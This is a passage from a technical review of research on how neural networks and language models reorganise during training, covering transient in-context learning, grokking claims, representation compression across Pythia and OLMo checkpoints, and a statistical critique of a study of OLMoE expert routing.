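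They explain it by the order in which such a network learns the parts of its target function. It first learns the average of the training tasks. Next comes a term that multiplies each y in the prompt by its x, adds up the results and applies the total to the new input:

$$\Big(\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\cdot x_{\text{new}}$$

With many examples, the sum in brackets is nearly proportional to the hidden coefficients, whether or not the task is new, so the network now generalises. Later, more complicated terms appear that depend on finer details of the training tasks and pull every prediction towards one of those tasks. On this account, the general solution is the specialised one before these later terms are added.

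Turnbull and Simon tested this in 12-layer transformers, which can change their features. They gave each transformer 256 tasks and altered the tasks' fourth-order statistics, which describe how much the tails of their distribution differ from those of a bell curve. The transformers began to memorise soonest on ordinary random tasks. Scaling these statistics down to 30% delayed memorisation, and when they were removed, the transformer kept generalising throughout training.

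The experiment is strong evidence that the shape of the task distribution matters as well as the number of tasks. It doesn't show that the transformers' features stayed fixed, but a fall in performance on new tasks doesn't prove that a network has reorganised. Levi and colleagues' linear model showed the same about a late jump in accuracy.

### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that a transformer can also lose in-context learning even when it still works for the task. They trained 12-layer transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled images and a final image that the network had to label. Three of the eight were from the same class as the final image. Every class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy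 the answer from the prompt or memorise which label belongs to which character.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the network was copying labels from the prompt by replacing those labels with 0 and 1 at random. Memorised labels don't help on this test, and random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy rose well above that level, then declined as the network came to rely on memorised labels. Most of the experiments ran for 50 million steps. An earlier study missed the decline because it stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak.

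Accuracy on the training prompts reached 100%, but the training loss was still falling as in-context learning faded. Singh and colleagues suggest that this remaining loss drives the change. Attention always puts a little weight on irrelevant parts of the prompt, which limits how much probability the model can give an answer it copies from there. It can give a memorised label a higher probability, which keeps lowering the loss after accuracy has stopped improving.

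A penalty on the squared weights kept in-context learning from fading throughout training, although too strong a penalty made it fade again. The penalty also left the network with little memorised knowledge. In grokking, weight decay can speed up the change from memorising to a general solution, while here the penalty preserved a general solution that the network had learned first. Both results make sense if the general solution needs smaller weights. Unlike in grokking, memorising the characters gave a lower cross-entropy in the long run.

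Making the network deeper had no consistent effect. More classes slowed the decline, as did wider embeddings, which supports the idea that the two strategies compete for space in the network's activations.

### The layer that changed its role

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a two-layer transformer small enough to analyze in detail, using prompts with only two labelled images. The network's final strategy was a hybrid. Its weights stored which label belongs to each character, but it could produce that label only if the label appeared somewhere in the prompt, even if it was paired with the wrong image.

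While the network was learning in context, attention heads in the first layer copied information about each image to the label after it. Second-layer heads then attended to the label whose image matched the final one and copied that label to the output. Later, each token attended to itself in the first layer, so the second-layer heads selected the label by its own identity instead of by its image.

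Singh and colleagues confirmed this by swapping weights between checkpoints. Putting the final checkpoint's second layer into earlier checkpoints barely changed the network's behaviour at any point after its initial jump in performance. When they froze the embeddings and first layer at some checkpoint, the network's behaviour stopped changing after that. These swaps are much stronger evidence of reorganisation than the accuracy curves, because they locate the change in one part of the network.

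The strategies also helped each other. When a network was trained on data that only in-context learning could solve, its loss stayed flat for a long time, but it learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had ended training with the hybrid strategy. The hybrid strategy therefore helps build a component that in-context learning needs, before it replaces in-context learning.

They summarised this in a model with four vectors. The vectors b and c stand for the shared second layer, a for the first layer's role in in-context learning and d for its role in the hybrid. Asterisks mark the correct values:

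$$L = \big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only when all its parts are right. The last term penalises using both strategies at once. Because μ is positive, only the hybrid can bring the loss to zero. But the vector d is eight times longer than the vector a and slower to learn, so a grows first and later shrinks back to zero.

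If μ is zero, the faster strategy has no long-run disadvantage and persists. To create this situation in the transformer, Singh and colleagues made the matching image in the prompt identical to the final image, which made copying easier. In-context learning then lasted until the end of training. It also showed no sign of fading in the larger networks from the 2023 experiments, although those networks hadn't fully lost it without the change either.

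A late reorganisation can therefore make generalisation worse, even when it lowers the training loss. Training with cross-entropy reinforces an ability only as far as it improves predictions on the training data. Copying from the prompt stopped being the best way to improve those predictions, and accuracy on very large inputs had little effect on the loss from the start. In grokking, training eventually produced the solution that worked on new problems, but this isn't guaranteed.

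### Smoothing, thresholds and small models

The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints are not at one. A walk that starts partway down a slope might find lower losses nearby, which would distort the estimate. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training by using a strong enough pull back to the checkpoint, but the estimates could be stable without matching the quantity in the theory. They leave open why the method seems to work away from a minimum.

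The stage boundaries also depend on choices that the theory doesn't determine. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the LLC curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time, and marked a boundary where the slope was zero or fell below a chosen threshold. More smoothing, a different threshold or wider gaps between checkpoints could merge stages or create new ones. The regression network went through the same five stages with five different seeds, so the stages aren't peculiar to one run. The collapsing weights and the errors on large inputs can also be seen without the LLC, so the evidence for the late change is stronger than the evidence for the exact steps at which LR3 and LR4 begin and end.

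All of these networks are tiny compared with language models, and none of the clear cases of late simplification or lost ability involved ordinary text. Singh and colleagues came closest in 2023, when they replaced the images with clusters of token embeddings from LLaMA, a family of language models. In-context learning still faded, and faster than with images. They also found that in-context learning lasts longer when there are many classes and when some are much more common than others. Text has both properties, so in language models the fading might take longer than any training run so far, or might not happen at all.

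## From surface statistics to longer-range structure in pretraining checkpoints

Researchers have compared released checkpoints of models trained on ordinary text and found large changes in the information the models use to predict the next token. The loss was still falling in almost every case, so this is evidence of reorganisation that is not visible in the loss curve, but not of learning after the loss has converged.

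### From word counts to copying

Suppose a model is reading the sentence "Maria Quell collected the letters that arrived on the day of the storm, and after lunch Maria Quell read them." Each word is one token, and the model has just read the second "Maria". If it had learned only how often each token occurs, it would predict "the", as it would after any other word. If it had learned which pairs are common, it would predict something that often follows "Maria", such as "was" or a common surname. If it had learned longer n-grams (sequences of n consecutive tokens), it would predict a verb, which usually follows "after lunch Maria".

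"Quell" is a rare surname, so none of these statistics would make it likely. But the model can predict it by finding the earlier "Maria" in the prompt and copying the token that followed it. Copying doesn't help with the last word, because "read" hasn't occurred before. To rank "them" above "it", the model has to connect "read" with "letters", 14 words earlier, rather than with the nearer singular noun "storm".

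Hoogland and colleagues documented most of this sequence in a small language model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. In stage LM1, the first 900 steps, the model learned how often pairs of tokens occur. The cross-entropy between its predictions and the pair frequencies in its training text was lowest at about step 900, when it was only 0.3 above the lowest possible value.

In LM2, which lasted until step 6,500, the model learned common sequences of three and four tokens. It also began to rely on the vectors that encode each token's position, since deleting them now increased its loss. The attention heads that would later do the copying had begun to share information before their attention patterns or the model's outputs measurably changed.

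Copying takes two kinds of head. At each position, a previous-token head in the first layer records the preceding token, so the vector at the first "Quell" includes a record of "Maria". At the second "Maria", an induction head in the second layer uses that record to attend to the first "Quell" and raises the probability that "Quell" comes next. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, two previous-token heads started to form in LM3 (steps 6,500 to 8,500). Two induction heads completed the circuit in LM4, which ended at step 17,000, and in-context learning improved as they formed.

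Hoogland and colleagues present this as a case study and don't claim that every language model goes through the same stages. Their tests also go no further than copying, so they don't cover a dependency like the one between "letters" and "them".

### Seeds that agree and then diverge

Comparing training runs makes it easy to see an even earlier stage, in which models' predictions reflect only the frequencies of single tokens. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights and five random seeds for each size. They measured the average KL divergence between the predictions of two models trained with different seeds, on 4,662 tokens of held-out text.

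Until about step 16, every model gave all tokens nearly the same probability. Models trained from different seeds then became much more alike until step 256, as their predictions approached the overall token frequencies. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they diverged sharply because they had started using context in different ways. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, starting at about the time their in-context learning improved. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had begun.

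The cross-entropy loss fell throughout, so the seeds' predictions were moving away from each other while they all moved closer to the true probabilities. This is possible because the seeds had reached nearly the same poor solution by step 256. They later came to agree fairly well on function words such as "the" and "of", but on rare tokens they disagreed more at the end of training than at the start.

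Fehlauer and colleagues compared only the models' predictions, so their results don't show how much the models' internal representations differed. The learning rate was also still rising during the early steps, which may have affected when the phases occurred.

### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li and colleagues looked at the representations directly. They used Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights, and the one- and seven-billion-weight versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models that the research institute AI2 trained on about four trillion tokens. At each checkpoint they ran 15,000 passages of web text through the model and calculated the effective rank of its final vectors. They also fitted a power law to the variance along the principal directions:

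$$\text{variance along direction } i \;\propto\; i^{-\alpha}$$

The hundredth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first if α is 0.5, and a hundredth if α is 1. A higher α therefore means that the representations are more concentrated in a few directions.

The representations first collapsed onto a few directions while the learning rate was rising. At step 1,000, OLMo-2-7B produced repetitive text that had little to do with the prompt. The models then used more directions during a long expansion, before the variance became concentrated in the leading directions again during a compression. Li and colleagues found the same order of phases in the intermediate layers, on other collections of text and in Pythia models with fewer than a billion weights. OLMo-2-7B may have gone through another expansion and compression late in its run, so the first compression isn't necessarily the last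 phase.

The loss curve gave no sign of the change from expansion to compression, but the loss was still falling when that change happened.

### Short phrases and trivia questions

To find out what the models were learning in each phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia with an n-gram model that has no fixed limit on n. To predict a token, this model finds the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs anywhere in the training data and counts which tokens followed it there. On trivia questions, the longest match was four tokens or fewer in 72% of cases. The comparison therefore mostly tests how well Pythia has learned short phrases, even though the n-gram model could use very long ones.

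The correlation between the two models' probabilities for the answers rose during the expansion phase, peaked late in that phase, then levelled off or fell slightly during compression. Pythia's accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, accuracy rose suddenly at about the time the correlation peaked, and most of the improvement came during compression.

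Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short phrases during expansion and how to use longer contexts during compression. The evidence for the second claim is weaker because trivia questions also test how many facts a model knows, and it may need more training just to learn the rarer ones. A more direct test of whether models use longer contexts would be to remove the distant part of each prompt and measure how much worse the predictions become at each checkpoint.

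Compression reduces the smaller directions' share of the total variance without making them unnecessary, at least for SciQ questions. OLMo-2-7B normally scores 0.970 on SciQ. As with Pythia-1B, keeping only the largest directions ruined its answers. It scored 0.155 with the largest ten, which is worse than the 0.25 expected from guessing among four answers, and 0.308 with the largest 50. Removing those 50 and keeping the rest left its score at 0.970.

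### Why the space might expand and then shrink

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a much simpler model, in which the features are a linear function of the input and the logits are a linear function of the features. Let F be the features of all the examples, W the output weights and A the errors (the predicted probabilities minus the correct answers). Gradient descent changes F and W at the rates

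$$\dot F = -\eta A W^{T}, \qquad \dot W = -\eta F^{T} A$$

The products FᵀF and WWᵀ then change at the same rate, so if they start out equal they stay equal. This means that the features and output weights share the same principal directions, with the same strength σᵢ in each. The strength changes at a rate of

$$|\dot\sigma_i| = \eta\,|g_i|\,\sigma_i$$

where gᵢ measures how well the errors line up with direction i. Stronger directions therefore tend to change faster. Early in training, the most frequent tokens limit how large gᵢ can be, and the model learns them first.

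In the simulation, the features of frequent tokens separated during the first phase. The whole space then expanded as the model became more confident about those tokens. When the model began to separate the rare tokens, it had too few dimensions to give each one its own direction, so it reused existing ones. The strongest direction grew fastest, and the effective rank fell.

The equation doesn't produce compression by itself. If g is the same for two directions, both grow by the same percentage and the effective rank stays the same. For the rank to fall, the errors have to line up better with the stronger direction, and whether they do depends on the data and the number of dimensions.

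Control experiments support this explanation. Compression disappeared when all tokens were equally common. It also disappeared when the model had three dimensions for four tokens. Three dimensions are enough because only the differences between logits matter. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, the effective rank rose quickly and then levelled off.

Language models meet both conditions, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions. But the analysis also assumes that learning from one example does not affect the predictions for any other, which Li and colleagues call unrealistic. Skewed frequencies and narrow representations can produce these phases in the simple model, but they may or may not be the main cause in a transformer, where the features are not linear.

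### Compression as the loss levels off

A later study, *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026), places the start of compression closer to a plateau. The researchers estimated how much information OLMo-2-7B's representations contain about the input tokens and the tokens that follow. They scaled each vector to the same length, compared it with random reference points and calculated how evenly the vectors were spread among those points. The more that knowing a token narrows the spread, the more information the representations contain about that token.

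The model first gained information about the tokens that followed. For most of the rest of training, it slowly lost information about the individual input tokens while keeping information about the output. This second phase began as the model's loss on web text started to level off. This is the closest the geometric evidence comes to showing reorganisation after convergence, but the loss was still falling at that point.

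OLMo-2-32B also compressed its representations, but OLMo-2-1B did not. The smaller model's measurements fluctuated and slowly moved away from the theoretical optimum, where a representation contains only the input information that helps with prediction. Li and colleagues report that the effective rank of OLMo-2-1B rose with longer pretraining. Size alone can't explain the difference, because Li and colleagues found compression in Pythia models smaller than OLMo-2-1B.

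Most of the information Conklin and colleagues found concerned the last four tokens or fewer. The one-billion-parameter model had more information about single tokens and less about their context than the larger models did. Longer sequences are too rare in the text to estimate the same way, so information about more distant context is part of what remains unexplained. The evidence that models learn longer dependencies late in training is therefore less direct than the evidence for n-grams and copying.

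Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, followed representations through a model's layers instead. They measured how easy it is to tell documents apart and how many directions the token representations within each document spread across. In eight trained models, both measures settled into a narrow range within the first few layers. In most untrained networks, they kept drifting. Song and colleagues interpret the training of Pythia-1.4B as a phase transition between these two kinds of behaviour, but comparing trained and untrained networks is too coarse to show when a change happened relative to the loss.

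### Layers that settle at different times

Some layers stop changing much sooner than others. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, used CKA to compare each layer's output during training with its output at the last checkpoint. After 20% of training, the average similarity in Pythia-2.8B was 0.8 for MLP layers and 0.7 for attention layers. In the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million weights, it was about 0.5. Earlier layers settled before later ones in models of every size they tested.

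This suggests that larger models do most of their reorganising early. But a CKA of 0.8 still allows changes as large as tripling one of two equal features. The last checkpoint is also only where the developers stopped training, so even a model that never settled would become more similar to that checkpoint as it got closer to it.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues found that attention layers tended to settle early when their weights had a high effective rank relative to their size. They measured this relationship using thresholds they chose themselves, such as a CKA of at least 0.45 after 10% of training. The correlation was perfect in the smallest model, which has only six layers, and 0.73 in the largest. For MLP layers in the largest model, it was only 0.11.

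Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied OLMo-1B, an earlier model from AI2. Its accuracy on subject–verb agreement mostly stopped improving after 33 billion tokens, about 1% of the training run, but its middle-layer activations kept changing until the end, at three trillion tokens. The plateau was in accuracy on one kind of grammar test, not in the loss. Bayazit and colleagues measured the change by cosine similarity, which a simple rotation of the representations would also lower, so this result alone doesn't establish that the model reorganised them.

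### Tracking features with crosscoders

Bayazit and colleagues also tracked particular features, using a method called a crosscoder. It describes the activations x from several checkpoints c with one shared list of features f:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^{c}_{\text{enc}}\,x_c + b\Big), \qquad \hat x_c = W^{c}_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the crosscoder's reconstruction of each checkpoint's activations. A penalty keeps most features at zero for any given text, which makes the active ones easier to interpret. Researchers can follow a feature through training because all the checkpoints share one list of features instead of having separate ones.

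For each of the 16,384 features in a crosscoder, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much the model's preference for the grammatical verb would change if they set the feature to zero. They divided the effect at each checkpoint by the total for all the checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, a feature for plural nouns that describe people, such as "students", had 2% of its total effect after one billion tokens, 68% after four billion and 30% at the end of training. A feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the end. A feature that responded to "man" was important after one billion tokens and at the end, but hardly mattered after four billion.

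Changes like these go beyond rotation and rescaling, because the model is relying on different features to make the same kind of choice. But the shares don't measure how much a feature matters overall, since a feature can account for 99% of a tiny effect. Pythia-1B had also learned most of this grammar by four billion tokens, while its loss was still falling.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to track features in general, not just grammatical ones. They report that most features begin to form around a specific point in training and that more complex ones appear later. They describe two phases, in which models learn first statistics and then features. This is consistent with the progression from n-grams to copying.

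### What correlations across checkpoints can't establish

Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational, and so is most research on checkpoints. In all six models they tested, SciQ accuracy was higher at checkpoints with lower effective rank, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.89. But as training continues, the model also sees more text, its loss falls and its learning rate usually falls. Any two quantities that mostly move in one direction will be correlated across the checkpoints of a single run, even if neither affects the other. Small p-values don't solve this problem, because neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all of their training and so are not independent observations.

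The correlations also don't show what causes what. Compression might help a model answer questions, or learning rare words might cause both the compression and the better answers. The learning rates for Pythia and OLMo-2 fell during training, which could also have contributed to the compression. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train new models with a constant learning rate, or control the effective rank during training and measure how well the models answer questions.

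Intervening on a checkpoint by deleting a feature can show that the checkpoint uses that feature, without showing why the feature developed or whether it led to a later ability.

### A task that gets worse while the loss falls

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) got closer to a causal explanation by moving weights between checkpoints. The test uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They counted how often the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name, "John" in this example.

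Pythia-160M scored near 50% at first, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 and later became almost perfect. Its loss on a fixed sample of text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, with no sign of the dip. The same dip occurred in nine other runs with different seeds, data orders or starting weights, and in the models with 410 million and one billion weights.

Part of the cause was a set of attention heads that copied the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin selected these heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another. They replaced each head's output with its average output on prompts without a repeated name, to remove the copying without inserting another name. This moved the logits towards the correct name in all three models. When they changed only the name the heads read at its first mention, the heads promoted the new name instead, which is good evidence that the heads were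 copying.

In the finished 160M model, another head lowers the logit of the repeated name. The share of this head's attention on the name's second mention rose from less than 1% at the bottom of the dip to 85% a thousand steps later. When Dahiya and Blondin put only this head's final weights into the checkpoint at the bottom of the dip, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 68.7%. Similar transplants raised it to 89.3% in the 410M model and 81.0% in the 1B model. The head is therefore an important part of the recovery, but other changes must have contributed too, because the checkpoints with transplanted weights still performed worse than the finished models.

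The model's use of the second "John" also reversed. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the internal vectors at that position with random ones of the same length. At the bottom of the dip, this raised the average logit difference (correct name minus repeated name) from −0.75 to +0.17, so the model did better without the information. In the finished model, it lowered the difference from +3.79 to −0.34. They found related reversals in two GPT-2 models and OLMo-1B, although these models may use different circuits.

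The experiments explain the dip better than a correlation could, but they don't explain why copying develops before suppression. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful only once the model has started to copy names, or that the order may come from the training data. Testing these explanations would mean changing the data or interfering with copying during training, then seeing when suppression develops.

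## Claims of grokking in language model pretraining

Three studies have described late improvements in language model pretraining as grokking. They use the word in different senses, and only one examined text on which the loss had already levelled off.

Researchers who study grokking in arithmetic can split a table of problems into a training part and an unseen part. Pretraining has no such table, and people test the model on tasks other than predicting web pages, such as answering exam questions. To look for grokking in pretraining, researchers have to decide what counts as a training example, what counts as an unseen one, and when the model has fitted the training examples.

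### Copying that lags behind the loss

In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) pretrained a transformer with 162 million weights on 40 billion tokens. Its loss fell quickly, but its ability to copy text from earlier in the prompt lagged and then rose abruptly to its maximum. Induction heads, which do the copying, formed in shallow layers before deeper ones. Lv and colleagues compare this with grokking, where circuits in deeper layers also form late, as in Wang and colleagues' two-step reasoning task. Regularisation, which helps networks grok, either made copying develop sooner or improved it.

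They also argue that the number of tokens did not affect how quickly copying developed, just as dataset size does not affect how quickly grokking happens. But in Power and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on smaller datasets took much longer to generalise.

Copying differs from grokking in a bigger way. A network that has memorised half of a division table gains almost nothing on those problems by learning to divide, whereas a language model that learns to copy gets better at predicting its training text as well as new text, because names and phrases recur in almost every document. Copying is therefore part of fitting the training text, and the loss is still falling when it develops. The study supports grokking in a loose sense, where one ability appears suddenly after most of the fall in the average loss.

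### Low-loss passages in OLMoE

Li, Fan and Zhou (2026), in *Grokking in Pretraining?*, make the stronger claim that generalisation on benchmarks can begin long after the loss on related training text has converged. They studied OLMoE, an open language model with seven billion weights, at ten checkpoints about 120,000 steps apart, between step 5,000 and step 1,100,000. They took 10,000 passages from the model's training data in each of four areas: mathematics, code, books (which they matched with common-sense questions) and chemistry.

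They count a passage as memorised from step t if its loss ℓ meets two conditions at that checkpoint and every later one:

$$\ell(t') \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad |\ell(t') - \ell(T)| \le \delta \qquad \text{for all } t' \ge t$$

where T is the last checkpoint. They set δ to 0.05 and chose ε separately for each area, so that 20–25% of the passages qualified before the last checkpoint.

"Converged" here means that the loss on a single passage has plateaued. This standard is loose because the loss can still fall by 0.05, about six times the gap between the loss of Liu and colleagues' 235-million-parameter transformer and the lowest possible loss on its synthetic grammar.

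"Memorised" is also a misleading word for these passages. Li, Fan and Zhou varied ε between 1.5 and 2.0 in a robustness check on the chemistry text. At a loss of 2.0, the model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 0.14, so it could not recite the passage. By contrast, the training loss in the modular addition experiments was close to zero.

The model had probably not yet read many of the passages when they counted as memorised. OLMoE's training was close to a single pass through its data. If the passages were spread evenly through that pass, fewer than one in 200 had appeared by step 5,000 and about one in nine by step 125,000, yet groups of passages counted as memorised at both checkpoints. Li, Fan and Zhou acknowledge that the loss on a passage can converge before the model reads it. They explain this as the model combining what it learned from other text, which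 they note earlier work might have called generalisation. If so, they measured the delay between one kind of generalisation, predicting new pages about mathematics, and another, solving mathematics problems.

### Matching passages with benchmark questions

To measure the delay, they grouped benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which OLMoE answered them correctly, allowing at most one later mistake. They used a separate model to turn the passages and questions into vectors, then matched each group of passages with a different group of questions to maximize total similarity. They also removed the 10% of questions that OLMoE was most likely to have seen in training.

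They plot four matched pairs, all from mathematics:

| Loss on the passages settled at step | Accuracy on the questions settled at step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

An earlier version of the study, *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), describes accuracy in these groups as staying near chance for a long time and then abruptly becoming perfect. But the abrupt rise follows from grouping questions by when the model started answering them correctly for good. If a model permanently learned to answer another tenth of the questions at each of ten checkpoints, its overall accuracy would rise in a straight line, yet each group's accuracy would jump from 0 to 100% between two checkpoints.

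The delays are also weak evidence. Li, Fan and Zhou chose the four earliest groups of passages for their four pairs because these leave the most checkpoints to observe afterwards. Starting early also leaves little room for a negative delay, since no question can become correct before the first checkpoint. Matching these four groups at random with ten groups of questions, one for each checkpoint, would make all four delays positive about 26% of the time.

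They also conclude that harder material takes longer to generalise, because the delay is longer for passages whose loss settled later. The four delays are one, three, three and four checkpoints long. A trend across four points, two of them tied, could easily have arisen by chance from the matching.

Li, Fan and Zhou say that the usual kind of grokking, in which a network fits most of its training data and later improves on most test problems at once, doesn't occur in pretraining. They call their finding "local grokking" because each group has its own delay. But fewer than about a quarter of the passages had met their criterion, and the model was still learning from the rest of its data, so the late gains on mathematics questions could have come from passages whose loss was still falling.

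### Fine-tuning before every test

The OLMoE checkpoints follow instructions poorly, so Li, Fan and Zhou fine-tuned each one before testing it. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. For mathematics, they trained each checkpoint on three passes through a set of worked problems. The accuracy they report therefore reflects both the checkpoint and its fine-tuning.

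Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that this makes it unclear whether the delay comes from pretraining alone. A late jump in accuracy could mean that the checkpoint had become easier to fine-tune, which would be interesting but is different from grokking. They also object that the study defines grokking through training loss, without a validation set.

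As a check, the researchers in the OLMoE study doubled the rank of the added weights from 32 to 64, which lets fine-tuning change the model more. On common-sense questions, the relation between accuracy and the model's internal measures hardly changed, so the result is less likely to depend on the choice of rank. The check can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning, because both versions include fine-tuning.

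### Routes through the experts

The more original part of the study examines what happens inside the model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. By recording which experts the model uses, researchers can get a rough picture of its computation that isn't available for most language models.

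For each passage and each of the 16 layers, Li, Fan and Zhou averaged the routing weights over all tokens and ranked the experts. They kept the highest-ranked experts until their weights added up to more than 0.7. The experts kept in each layer, listed in order, form the passage's route, which might begin with experts 3, 1 and 5 in the first layer and end with experts 9 and 1 in the last. They measured the distance between two routes by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other.

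Unlike many measures of change in representations, a distance of this kind would stay the same if every vector in a layer and the router's weights rotated together, because the model would still pick the same experts. A change in the distance therefore points to a change in how the model divides up its computation.

Within each area, the routes of memorised passages became more alike after the loss on those passages had settled. The early layers changed most, while in the last layer the routes became less alike. Averaged over all four areas, the distance between routes was between about 525 and 555 edits at every checkpoint, so the overall change was at most about 6%. That range also fits poorly with the researchers' description of the routes as almost identical near the start of training.

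Routers can change for reasons unrelated to generalisation. Developers usually train them to spread work evenly among the experts, for example, and this load balancing affects every passage. Li, Fan and Zhou compared mathematics passages with code passages and found that the distance between their routes fluctuated without a steady fall. They also measured how evenly the routers used the experts in about 141,500 pairs of passages, and found that this explained only about 6% of the variance in distance. Together, these results make a general effect of load balancing unlikely. It would help to know whether routes also became more alike for passages from the same area that never met the criterion for memorisation. If they did, the change would have little to do with memorisation.

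The other measure follows one passage through the layers. Each router has a weight vector for every expert, and e_ℓ is the average of these vectors in layer ℓ, weighted by how much the passage used each expert. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the measure is

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\frac{\cos(e_\ell, e_{\ell+1})}{\max_{\ell}\cos(e_\ell, e_{\ell+1})}$$

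where L is the number of layers. If all neighbouring layers are equally well aligned, C is 0. If their alignment is on average half that of the best-aligned pair, C is 0.5. So a lower C means smoother routing, as the paper states. Yet the paper calls C "consistency", reports that consistency increased during training, and gives it positive correlations with accuracy of up to 0.99. Taken literally, these would mean that the model did better as its routing became more erratic.

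The most likely explanation is that Li, Fan and Zhou reversed the sign before calculating the correlations. The labels in their plot of both measures against accuracy also appear to be swapped, with values around 0.3 for edit distance and around 685 for consistency. These are probably presentation errors, but readers can't confirm the direction of the effect from the definition and the table alone.

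### High correlations from a few checkpoints

Li, Fan and Zhou propose the two routing measures as a cheap way to monitor generalisation, because they need only training data. Their main evidence is how closely each measure followed benchmark accuracy across checkpoints:

| Correlation with accuracy | Mathematics | Code | Common sense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between routes | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
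| Consistency across layers | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

A loss that is useful for predicting accuracy should have a strong negative correlation with it. Here the correlations are weak or positive, while those for the routing measures are close to perfect.

But a shared trend is enough to produce correlations this high, a problem that also affects other correlations across checkpoints. For example, the numbers 1 to 6 have a correlation of 0.98 with their squares and a rank correlation of exactly 1.

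The loss correlations are low for a related reason. In the plot of validation loss against accuracy, the loss varies only between about 2.695 and 2.700. Most of the remaining variation in such a flat loss is noise, so it can't closely track accuracy, which is still rising. The comparison shows that the loss was a poor guide to accuracy over these checkpoints, but not that routing is a better guide than any other quantity with a trend, such as the number of training steps.

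Li, Fan and Zhou also used fewer than ten checkpoints, because they included only those after accuracy had begun its lasting rise. The rank correlations in their table indicate how many remained. They include 0.9487, 0.9747 and 0.9856, the values that four, five and six checkpoints give when two rankings agree except for one tie. With four independent points, a correlation must exceed 0.95 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. Three of the four routing correlations for mathematics and chemistry would fall below that threshold, and checkpoints from one run are not independent.

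They repeated the analysis on nanoMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 55 million weights that they trained on about 25 billion tokens of web text. Routes again became more alike after the loss on memorised passages had settled. They tested this model without fine-tuning it, which partly answers the objection about LoRA. The correlations were again high, with absolute values between 0.81 and 1.00.

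The researchers sampled ten checkpoints, but every rank correlation in the nanoMoE table is a multiple of 0.1, which is expected with five untied checkpoints but not with ten. One of the ordinary correlations is −1.0000, which would be remarkable for five noisy measurements. The routing trend is more credible now that it has appeared in a second model, but the correlations have the same weakness as before.

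A better test would remove the shared trend. Researchers could check whether an unusually large change in routing between two checkpoints coincides with an unusually large gain in accuracy. They could also train several models for the same number of steps on different data and see whether those with more similar routes do better.

The study also offers a theoretical reason why similar routes might help. It defines a matrix H whose entry for two inputs is large when the model sends both to the same experts and those experts treat them alike. The bound on the model's error then includes a term that grows with

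$$d_{\text{eff}} = \mathrm{Tr}\big(H(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\big)$$

where λ is the strength of regularisation. Each eigenvalue h of H contributes h/(h + λ), which is near 1 if h is much larger than λ and near 0 if it is much smaller. So d_eff roughly counts the independent patterns that the model can fit. Fewer patterns leave less room for fitting noise.

The theorem assumes that routes stay fixed throughout training, but it is meant to explain a finding that they change. It also covers only a single layer trained with squared error, and it gives an upper limit on the error, which can fall even if the error itself doesn't. The supporting experiment compared small models trained with different frozen routers and found that more varied routes went with a higher d_eff. This shows that the two measures of complexity are related, but the experiment doesn't follow routing through training.

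The OLMoE results are reasonable evidence that a large model keeps changing how it routes text after its loss on that text has plateaued. They support grokking in the weaker sense that a model keeps reorganising while its loss on particular passages is nearly flat. They provide little evidence for the stronger sense, in which a model memorises examples and later learns to handle unseen ones, because the model may not have seen many of the "memorised" examples.

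### Grammar items in and out of the training text

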